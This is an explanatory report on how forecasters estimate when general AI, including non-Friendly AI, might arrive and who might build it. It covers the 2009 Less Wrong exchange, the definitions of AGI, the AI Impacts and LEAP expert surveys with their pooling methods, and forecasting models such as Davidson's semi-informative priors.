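# When non-Friendly general AI might arrive, and who might build it: how the dates are estimated

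## The question and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is an AI system that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers have wanted to build one since the field of AI began in the 1950s, and forecasters have long tried to predict when somebody will succeed. These forecasts are called timelines. In November 2009, a reader of Less Wrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, asked Eliezer Yudkowsky how soon "non-Friendly" general AI might be developed. Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation that aimed to build a safe general AI. The reader wanted confidence intervals and a separate estimate for each possible originator: research, the military, industry, or unplanned evolution from AI that was not yet general.

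### The exchange

The question was posted in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky: Ask Your Questions*, a thread that opened on 11 November 2009 and let members vote on what Yudkowsky should answer on video. Two people replied in writing. Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, put the probability at slightly less than 10% by 2030 and slightly more than 85% by 2080, provided civilisation continued more or less as it was. He thought that which method would get there first depended on how far ahead one looked, and that methods inspired by the brain would tend to come later but were more likely overall. A member with the username alyssavance, writing on the Institute's behalf, gave no date but mentioned a mathematical model that the Institute had been building since the summer of 2008.

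Yudkowsky also answered the question, which was seventeenth of thirty in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky: Video Answers*, filmed on 11 December. He said he had no idea what the odds were, and that giving confidence intervals felt like making up numbers. He did say that he wasn't acting like someone who expected unfriendly AI to kill him tomorrow, or like someone who thought the world could safely take until 2050, but he would not call this a probability estimate. He was more willing to rank the possible developers, though again without numbers.

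He did describe how the odds would change over time. He thought they were getting worse, which means that the hazard rate, the chance that the milestone comes in a given year if it has not come before, keeps rising. The probability that the milestone first arrives in a particular year would still climb for a while and then fall, because in later years it is increasingly likely to have happened already. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second, and so on. In the tenth year it is 10%, and there is a 63% chance that the milestone has not yet come, so the chance of arrival in that year is 10% of 63%, or 6.3%. By the twentieth year the hazard rate has doubled to 20%, but the chance that the milestone is still to come has fallen to 13%, so the chance of arrival in that year is only 2.6%.

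Years later, Yudkowsky was still reluctant to give a date. In a 2016 reader comment on the economics website Econlib, he called timelines the hardest part of AGI to forecast. He and Nate Soares published a book on the danger in 2025. On its website, under the heading *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they name no year and write that it may take another ten years or a breakthrough may come tomorrow.

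That leaves Vassar's two numbers as the only dated probabilities in the replies to the question, and he gave no reasoning for them. Elsewhere in the thread, a participant called timtyler suggested that the Institute had a financial interest in frightening people, and Vassar replied by asking how many people were getting rich from worrying about AGI. His own estimate put the chance of a non-Friendly general AI within twenty years below 10%, which would be a poor way to frighten people into donating.

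### Three matters in one question

The reader had run together a distribution over dates, a division of that distribution among developers, and a condition on the system's goals. They fit together by multiplication. For a given year and a given kind of developer:

P(this developer is first, by that year, with a non-Friendly AI) = P(general AI exists by that year) × P(this developer was first, given that it exists) × P(it is non-Friendly, given that this developer was first by then)

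To use invented figures, if the chance of general AI by some year is 50%, the chance that a company develops it is 60%, and the chance that its goals are non-Friendly is 80%, the combined chance is 24%. Any of these factors may change from one year to the next. Vassar makes this point about methods when discussing brain-inspired ones, and it also applies to developers if different organisations favour different methods.

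His own reply is ambiguous because it doesn't separate the factors. He was answering a question about non-Friendly AI, so read literally, his 85% covers only non-Friendly AI, and the remaining 15% or less must include both the cases where Friendly AI comes first and those where neither arrives by 2080. But he may equally have meant general AI of any kind. He also assumed that civilisation would continue, which is awkward because a non-Friendly AI could itself end it. *Survey: Risks from AI*, a questionnaire on the same subject, has a clearer proviso. Respondents were to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress, which rules out a nuclear war before the milestone but leaves open what happens after it.

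### What counts as general AI

Forecasters do not all define general AI the same way. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, defined it for one forecasting report as a program, or several, able to perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. Another Coefficient Giving page starts from a looser definition, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's "high-level machine intelligence", which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The page then tightens "most" to 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

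These differences can easily move a date by years. A system as good as the average worker in most professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but not Open Philanthropy's, because the best workers would still beat it. A system that beat everybody but cost more than a salary to run would fail a definition that requires it to be cheaper than a human worker. Professions also include plumbing and nursing, so a definition based on them can bring in robotics, which a definition based on cognitive tasks leaves out. In his video, Yudkowsky talked about programs that modify themselves and happen on a way to keep going, which is a different event from building a machine that can do everybody's job.

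If every system that meets definition A also meets definition B, a consistent forecaster cannot expect A to be met before B. So when two groups of experts give dates twenty years apart, they may be using different definitions rather than disagreeing.

In this report, "general AI" and "AGI" mean a system that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks people can do. Where a forecaster uses a different definition, we give it with the forecast. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) is used as in the surveys by the research group AI Impacts, to mean that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's use of the same term.

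### Friendly and non-Friendly

Friendly AI, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's term for a general AI designed to have goals that are good for people and to keep them. Keeping them matters because he had in mind a system that rewrites itself many times (a billion, in one of his video answers) and becomes far cleverer than its makers. A goal that drifted a little with each rewrite would not last.

Non-Friendly AI is any general AI that lacks this property. A machine with no hostility to people is still non-Friendly if its aim has nothing to do with them. Read strictly, the term also covers a machine that turns out harmless by luck, because nobody designed it to be good for people. An obedient AI can be non-Friendly too. According to the Econlib post that Yudkowsky replied to in 2016, dangerously "un-nice" AI is plausible only because many governments would build it on purpose. Such a system might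 do exactly what its owners wanted, but its goals would be bad for the people it was used against.

"Non-Friendly" describes an AI's design and goals, so anyone who expects such an AI to cause a disaster has to argue for that separately. The term matters for timing because, as a commenter under the video answers pointed out, every Friendly AI is also a general AI. Whoever builds one must solve the problem of general AI and must also solve it in a particular way. Yudkowsky feared that once enough people understood how intelligence works, somebody would use that knowledge to build the simpler, careless version first.

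### Reading a range of dates

Forecasters usually state a timeline as three years, by which they think the milestone has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. Suppose one forecaster, Ana, gives 2030, 2040 and 2075, and another, Ben, gives 2037, 2040 and 2044. Both put even odds on arrival by 2040, so a newspaper that printed only that date would report that they agree. But Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that general AI arrives by 2030, and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2075 or never. Ben gives almost no chance to either. Somebody who has to have safety measures ready in time should care most about the 10% date, on which Ana and Ben differ by seven years.

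The stretch from the 10% date to the 90% date holds 80% of a forecaster's probability. Vassar gave an early and a late date of this kind but no middle one, with a little over 75% of his probability lying between 2030 and 2080. Those two points don't determine his even-odds date, which would be about 2057 if the probability were spread evenly over the fifty years, or about 2046 if the hazard were constant at about 3.5% a year. Other forecasters name the single most likely year, which is usually earlier than the even-odds date because timelines tend to have a long tail on the late side. The commenter who told Yudkowsky to consult the AI researcher Shane Legg reported that Legg put the peak chance for an AI that copies the brain's algorithms at around 2028. Vassar, writing within months of this, put less than 10% on AI arriving by any route by 2030, and thought that the brain-inspired routes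 would come late.

People in these discussions call such ranges confidence intervals, as the reader did in 2009. The term is fine if it isn't taken in its textbook sense, which applies to repeated sampling. If pollsters drew many samples of a thousand voters in the same way and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. The first general AI will arrive at most once, so there is no population of first arrivals to sample. An 80% interval for its date is a range to which one person assigns an 80% probability, which statisticians would call a "credible interval". The only way to test such intervals is to check, over many forecasts, whether about 80% of events fall inside them.

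"Confidence interval" is also used more loosely. In 2021 Open Philanthropy put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%, said that other plausible assumptions gave 1% to 18%, and called that range a confidence interval. The range covers probabilities for one fixed date and reflects how much the answer depends on subjective choices about the inputs. From here on, a confidence interval means a range of dates that contains a stated share of a forecaster's own probability.

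Yudkowsky's complaint about pulling numbers out of thin air applies to all of these. A number can look more precise than the knowledge behind it, and he felt that inventing one would fail to convey even what he did know. But a forecaster who knows very little can show that by giving a 10% date and a 90% date a century apart. Yudkowsky's own remark about 2050 already rules out some distributions. Others can also compare a number with later forecasts and eventually with events, which they can't do with "I have no idea".

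### Kinds of developer

The reader's four originators correspond to four classes of developer. A 2011 survey at Oxford later used a similar division in its questions. The entries in Yudkowsky's ranking need some sorting before they fit these classes.

| Class | Wording in 2009 | Yudkowsky's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Company | industry | first for start-ups, hedge funds and the like; fourth for factories |
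| University or small research group | research | second |
| Military or government | military | third |
| Nobody on purpose | unplanned evolution from non-general AI | last, as not very likely |

He first ranked academic research highest, because academics can try speculative ideas, but then put commercial work above it, which he said "wasn't quite on the list". He took "industry" to mean car factories, where people automate ordinary processes and have no reason to push at theoretical limits, and ranked it fourth. He conceded that Google could count as industry, though it was the sort of firm he had meant by commercial, so the word "industry" in the question could cover both his first and fourth choices. He ranked the military third because it can hire clever people and give them a lot of computing power. As for unplanned evolution, he argued that anything that could happen by itself would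 happen sooner because people were trying to bring it about.

That ranking was for non-Friendly AI. He expected a Friendly AI, if one was ever built, to come from a group small enough to have no defectors, so the ranking of developers depends on which kind of AI is meant.

Real projects don't fit neatly into these classes. A company may build a system under a military contract, with officers present. A professor may start a firm with colleagues and ideas from the university. Legg, for example, was an academic researcher in 2009, co-founded the start-up DeepMind in 2010, and became a Google employee when Google bought it in 2014. An open-source project may have contributors from all of these places without belonging to any of them. Sorting by funding, by staff and by ownership of the computers would often put the same project in three different classes.

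From here on, "the developer" means the body that sets the aims of the first project to reach the milestone and could order that project to stop. A company that sells its own system to an army still counts as a company. If a defence ministry decides what the system is for and when work on it ends, the project is military, even if a company employs every engineer. A spin-off counts as a company once its own management takes charge. Volunteers who jointly run an open-source project count as a small research group. If outsiders use a firm's published code to reach the milestone, the outsiders are the developer.

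"Nobody on purpose" takes precedence over the other three classes. It applies when the people in charge were not trying to build general AI, whoever employs them. A laboratory that aims at general AI and reaches the milestone a year earlier than it expected has still done so on purpose. If control changes hands late, for instance because a government takes over a company's project in its last months, the developer is whoever is in charge on the day the system reaches the milestone.

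## Asking experts for dates

Vassar's two dates were one man's guess. Expert elicitation instead uses a fixed procedure to ask a few hundred informed people for their estimates and combine the answers. Some of the organisers' choices move the final date by decades.

### From a question to a pooled date

Anyone surveying experts must first choose whom to ask. People who go to conferences on general AI have probably thought hardest about it, but are also likely to be optimists. Somebody who thinks the goal is centuries away seldom makes a career of it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list of about twenty such surveys, gives both reasons for suspecting that these researchers' dates are too early. Machine-learning researchers in general have less of this bias but also know less about the subject.

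The organisers then have to word the milestone. Along with its definition of HLMI, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. It also tells them to judge what machines could do, whether or not anybody uses them for it, so a country that banned robot surgeons could still have HLMI.

Respondents usually give three numbers, in one of two formats. With fixed probabilities, they name the years by which they think general AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. With fixed years, they estimate the chance that it arrives within, for example, ten, twenty and fifty years. Someone with settled views would give the same forecast in either format, but few people have settled views on this, and a respondent who reads "fifty years" may take it as a hint about what a sensible answer looks like. AI Impacts randomly assigns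 each respondent one format for the whole questionnaire.

Three points leave gaps, so the analyst fits a curve through them. Suppose Carla, answering in 2026, gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2046 and 90% by 2086, which is 5, 20 and 60 years away. One convenient curve is the log-logistic, on which the odds of arrival grow as a power of the time t that has passed:

p / (1 − p) = (t / m)^s

Here p is the probability that the milestone has arrived, m is the number of years until the odds are even, and s sets how steeply the odds rise. Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line when the logarithm of the odds is plotted against ln t. Carla's three probabilities correspond to odds of 1/9, 1 and 9, and the least-squares line through them has m = 18.2 and s = 1.76. The fitted curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after 5.2, 18.2 and 63.3 years.

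Carla said 2046, but the analyst's curve gives 2044, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points. An equally respectable Weibull curve, fitted the same way, would have given 2048. The analyst's curve also gives probabilities that Carla never stated, such as 26% by 2036. AI Impacts uses a third family, the gamma distribution, which serves the same purpose but takes a computer to fit. These choices matter enough that AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse the forecasts.

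The last step is to pool the curves. Two more invented respondents, David and Emil, have answers that happen to fit the log-logistic exactly.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla (fitted) | 2031 | 2044 | 2089 |
| David | 2031 | 2041 | 2071 |
| Emil | 2056 | 2116 | 2296 |
| Pooled by taking the median date | 2031 | 2044 | 2089 |
| Pooled by averaging probabilities | 2032 | 2053 | about 2175 |

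To pool by median, the analyst takes the middle of the three dates in each column, which here is always Carla's. To pool by averaging, the analyst picks a year and takes the mean of the three probabilities. David puts the probability of arrival by 2044 at 59%, Carla at 50% and Emil at 4%. The mean is 38%, so the group reaches even odds only in 2053.

The median doesn't depend on how far out the outliers are. If Emil changed his answer to "never", the median dates would stay the same, but the average curve would reach 50% in about 2056 and could not rise above 67%, so it would give no 90% date. Both methods are valid. The median describes a typical respondent, while the average is what you would believe if you thought each of the three equally likely to be right. Readers who compare two surveys need to know which method the analysts used, especially for the late dates.

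### Müller and Bostrom

For several years the most cited survey was one that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, using the definition quoted earlier. They polled four groups and reported medians.

| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences of 2012 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
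| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most prominent AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

These figures are some evidence that AGI researchers are less optimistic than one might expect. The people at the AGI conferences gave the same 10% and 50% dates as the prominent researchers, most of whom had no particular connection with AGI, and differed only in being surer that it would come by the 2060s. But only 29 of the prominent researchers replied, and the 71 who didn't may have been the ones who thought the question silly.

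### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts has put nearly identical questions to researchers four times. Katja Grace, who leads the project, explains the method in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. Her team writes individually to everyone it can reach who published in a given year at certain leading conferences or in a leading journal. The invitation describes the subject only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about danger have no special reason to accept. The team pays respondents, and in one round it paid them $50. Before the survey, it had trial respondents think aloud while answering, to learn how they understood each question.

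| Answers given | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | see below |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The first three rounds also have published 10% dates for HLMI: 2025, 2029 and 2027. The HLMI figures come from fewer people than the table might suggest, because the team shows most questions to only a random part of the sample so that it can fit more in. AI Impacts lists 461 respondents for the 2022 dates and 1,714 for the 2023 dates.

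AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the results of the latest round. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site, reports that they came out in September 2026, and that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The answers are the newest in the series, but they were 21 months old when published and predate the AI developments of 2025 and 2026.

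The date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the milestone came closer by about a year per year. Then the date moved thirteen years earlier in a little over one year. The release of ChatGPT in between is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts had also widened its pool from two publication venues to six. Grace notes that the larger pool gave similar answers to earlier ones about the risk of extinction, but this is only indirect evidence about dates. The further five-year shift by December 2024 is easier to interpret, because the six venues were the same.

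The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala that found forecasts clustering 15 to 25 years ahead of when they were made, though in a limited dataset. Some readers dismiss all such dates because general AI always seems to be about twenty years off, but the AI Impacts answers don't fit that pattern well. If researchers had kept saying "in twenty years", the date would have moved eight years later between 2016 and 2024. Instead, it moved nineteen years closer. The last two rounds do fall inside the 15-to-25-year window, so the next one or two will be a better test.

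AI Impacts averages probabilities, which helps explain its late 90% dates for HLMI. These were 2288 in the 2022 round and 2186 in 2023, both more than ninety years later than any of Müller and Bostrom's. Its stricter definition pushes the dates later, and a minority of respondents like Emil would have much the same effect.

### Tasks and occupations

The last column of the table shows a strange result. AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labor", defined as the point when, for any occupation, somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions come with the same instructions about juries and feasibility. In the latest round, the even-odds date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labor.

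An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Yet the researchers' answers put full automation 56 years after HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted himself. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views, and a gap this large must come from the questions.

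The gap between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation of all occupations also recurs across surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers on full automation from the 2016 survey as a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. In the 2022 survey, the dates for a 50% chance of each were 104 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a gap of 69 years for 2023, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. The gap has been shrinking, mainly because the date for full automation has come forward faster than the one for HLMI.

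According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large, but suspect that the definitions and the way the questions were asked account for part of it. One plausible reason is that the occupation question mentions particular jobs. Respondents who have just thought about surgeons or novelists have hard cases in mind, whereas "every task" is abstract and may make them think of what machine-learning papers measure. They may also find it hard to imagine that an occupation could be automatable while people still work in it, despite the instructions about adoption.

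Whichever explanation is right, there is no more reason to take 2042 than 2098 as the date that AI researchers believe in. Newspapers nearly always print 2042. Definitions also get lost when the results are retold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap but describes HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's words, as doing most professions about as well as a typical human. If the milestone were that easy, a gap of several decades would be unremarkable.

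HLMI includes physical work as well as the cognitive tasks that define general AI, so a consistent forecaster would expect general AI at the same time or sooner. If the respondents were consistent, 2042 would be a late estimate for the milestone the Less Wrong reader asked about. But their answers about occupations are good evidence that they weren't.

Asking experts about past progress instead of future dates can produce even later estimates. The economist Robin Hanson informally asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Almost all of those whose subfield had not already reached that level said it had moved less than 10% of the way. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take more than two centuries. The method is attractive because it relies on progress the experts have seen first-hand instead of on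 their predictions. But AI Impacts asked similar questions in 2016 and, at a first look, did not find such long timelines, so Hanson's result may be partly due to his small sample or the assumption of a steady pace.

### Who answers

Grace argues that a response rate of 10% or 15% is ordinary for a mailing of this size. In a review of 199 surveys that she cites, the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for lists of over 20,000 people was only about 10%. A rival survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. Of the people who started the 2023 questionnaire, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

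Non-response biases the survey's dates if non-respondents would have given different ones. Grace's team looked up public details of many non-respondents to the 2023 round. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of the population, so their lower participation can't have changed the result much. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate, and those who answered expected HLMI earlier than the other respondents did. Correcting for that would make the estimated date slightly earlier.

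Some people refuse to take part because they object to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he disliked its perspective, particularly the questions that told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist. Those questions are about consequences, but when a sceptic declines the survey because of them, it also loses his estimate of the date. Grace thinks that such people are few. A tiny informal poll suggested that around a tenth of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, and she doubts that the share is that high.

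A more serious gap is at the leading AI companies. Portfolio reports that the authors think the 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers there, because these firms now publish less at the venues from which the team draws its names. Those researchers see unreleased systems, but they may also have been influenced by their employers' hopes. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, describe interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical than those at the leading labs that AI research by machines would lead to explosive growth. Anyone who expects such growth will tend to expect general AI early. If company researchers in the big survey held the same views in the same proportion, including more of them would probably make its date earlier too.

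Both of the biases that anyone has carefully measured or reasoned out suggest that the AI Impacts date for HLMI is later than the field as a whole believes. Both are far smaller than the effect of asking about occupations.

### A panel that forecasts itself

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025. LEAP surveys a standing group every month. The members are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The institute also puts many of the questions to a sample of the public.

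The panel's first published results led to an argument over wording. The institute had described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. The institute then announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

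Yarrow Bouchard quoted the survey's actual question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025). It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made. The 23% was therefore a forecast of the share of the panel that would choose the scenario. The writer titotal made the same point in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

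The difference is easy to miss, because in one special case it disappears. A panellist who thinks it through would arrive at the expected vote like this:

expected share for "rapid" = P(rapid) × (share who would choose it if it had happened) + P(not rapid) × (share who would choose it anyway)

Suppose a panellist gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance. She expects 95% of her colleagues to choose it if it happens, and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, because they are enthusiasts or because reality falls between two of the descriptions. The share she expects to choose it is therefore 9.5% + 13.5% = 23%. Another panellist gives the scenario a 40% chance, but expects only half the panel to recognise it if it happens and 5% to choose it if it doesn't. His expected share is 20% + 3%, which is also 23%. The expected share always equals the probability only if the whole panel would recognise the scenario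 when it happened and nobody would choose it when it hadn't. This also assumes that panellists report an average. Someone who thinks "moderate" is the most likely outcome, and expects everyone to agree about it afterwards, might write 0% for "rapid".

A second complaint was that panellists had only three descriptions to choose from. A commenter under titotal's post argued that even the slowest was more ambitious than what many of them would have forecast unprompted. Anyone who expected less still had to call it the best match. Bouchard also pointed to a 2023 survey on existential risk in which the institute itself had found that changing the wording altered people's estimates.

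The institute accepted the point about wording and had rewritten the passage in its report by 21 November, according to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025). In the new version, which is accurate, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". But the old version had already spread. In December 2025, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still described the figure as a 23% chance on a technology blog, and contrasted it with the views of industry leaders who expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

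### The panel's date for AGI

The institute kept the idea of letting the panel be the judge, but used it more carefully, when it asked about general AI in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition. AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote to the same article has another definition, with top human performance as the standard and no limit on cost.)

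Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. Majority agreement either happens or doesn't, so panellists can give it a probability directly, which avoids the earlier mistake of converting a share of votes into a probability.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, on that condition, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The institute's heading for these results omits the condition and gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050". A single forecaster with exactly the median expert's numbers would put the overall chance of agreement at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability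 reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 on a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. This conversion is rough, because multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products, but it does show that the panel's date for even odds is several years later than 2050.

A vote is a reasonable way to settle a question that has no agreed test, but it means the panellists are partly predicting how they themselves will vote. A system could meet the definition for years before most of them conceded it, or they might, in their enthusiasm, accept one that fell short. A panellist who expects general AI in 2035, and then five years of argument before most of the panel accepts that it has arrived, should answer 2040.

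That may help explain why the panel gave a later date for AGI than AI Impacts respondents gave for HLMI, which is a harder milestone. HLMI has to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The panel's AGI need not do physical work, may fail at a tenth of the tasks and may cost five times as much as a person, so it should arrive well before HLMI. But the panel's middle date is 2050 even before allowing for the condition, while the AI Impacts respondents, who answered about sixteen months earlier, said 2042. Delay in reaching agreement and the requirement that the system be on sale could each account for some of the difference. The two groups are also different people, and the analysts pooled their answers differently. Nobody has asked one group both questions, so there is no way to tell how much each factor contributes.

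One clear advantage of a standing panel is that the institute can ask the same people again. In Wave 8 it repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A change of sample might explain part of the jump in the AI Impacts series, but it cannot explain this rise. The shift was modest for nine months in which AI advanced quickly, and 74% of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

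A much smaller survey from October 2026 gave very different results. Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, and the Romanian technology site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of those who answered, 22.3% thought that it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, another 19.4% expected it in three to five, and 3.9% thought that nobody could ever build it. If the forecasts for the next five years proved right by the respondents' own standards, a majority of the sample would agree by the end of 2031 that general AI exists. However, the sample is tiny, and the definition is far looser than the panel's because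 it doesn't require AI to outperform people in every occupation.

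## Forecasting models and their current dates

A survey respondent who writes "2042" has to weigh several factors at once, such as how fast computers will improve, how hard the remaining problems are, and whether a war will interrupt the work. With a forecasting model, the modeller estimates each factor separately, states how they combine, and has a computer calculate the dates. The estimates are still guesses, but a critic can change one and see how far the date moves.

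### The Uncertain Future

The Singularity Institute replied to the 2009 question by offering a model called The Uncertain Future, a web application. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues had presented it four months earlier at a conference in Spain, in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (2009).

The user draws a probability distribution for each input. The inputs include how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) will last, how much computation it takes to model a human brain, how likely a nuclear war or other major disruption is, and how likely people are to speed up science by enhancing human intelligence. Expert opinions appear beside each entry box, so a user who understands chips but not nuclear strategy can use an expert's estimate of the risk of war.

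The application combines these inputs in a continuous-time Bayesian network. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current state of its causes. In an invented example, general AI arrives at a rate of 3% a year in peacetime but only 0.5% a year after a nuclear war, and such a war breaks out at a rate of 1% a year. The risk of war then lowers the chance of general AI within fifty years from 78% to 68%. The real network has more variables and produces a probability distribution over possible futures, including the date of general AI.

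Rayhawk and colleagues wanted to counter overconfidence in a single scenario. Psychologists have found that people, including experts, place too much trust in scenarios they can easily picture. A scenario with five independent steps, each 70% likely, has only a 17% chance of coming true. Many users of the application found that they had given less than half of their probability to the future they had thought of as the main one.

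Users could change the numbers but not the arrows. Rayhawk and colleagues called the application an early trial with many simplifications. Its dates depended on what each user entered, so the Institute could give the Less Wrong reader the application but not a single date.

### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains how Open Philanthropy arrived at its 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He imagines somebody who has known only two things since the field began in 1956: how much effort was going into AI, and that nobody had yet built AGI. In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial that might have succeeded and didn't. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

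p = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success on the very first trial, and v sets how quickly failures lower that chance. A small v means that they lower it fast. When v is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is:

P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule for events about which one knows nothing is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. With 64 failures by the end of 2020 and 16 years left until the end of 2036, it gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI by then. Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. He looks instead at how long comparable projects have taken, such as a serious scientific field's attempts to build an ambitious technology, and settles on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. This corresponds to a 25% chance in the first century of effort.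 The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 then becomes 16/379, or 4%.

The other half of the 8% comes from counting effort differently. If a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work AI researchers have done, the central estimate is 8%. If it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest systems, the estimate is 15%, because Davidson expected computing power to grow quickly. He gives each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. The weighted average is 8.1%, close to the result of his full calculation, which also adjusts the weights for the failures so far.

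Those 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Anyone who puts the chance by 2036 far below 5% must therefore have a reason other than these failures, such as a belief that AGI was always going to take many centuries.

If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, the calendar-year version will have 70 failures and ten years to go, and its estimate will fall to 10/379, or 2.6%. It will fall because the model leaves out how close AI has come, which Davidson lists among its weaknesses. His later Full Takeoff Model, which estimates how much computing power AGI needs and how far AI will speed up its own development, originally predicted AGI in 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that newer data move his model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

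### From task lengths to automated research

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its December 2025 model starts from measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives AI models programming tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human programmer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023 and GPT-5 could do three-hour tasks in August 2025. Task length therefore grew 45-fold in 29 months, doubling every 5.3 months on average.

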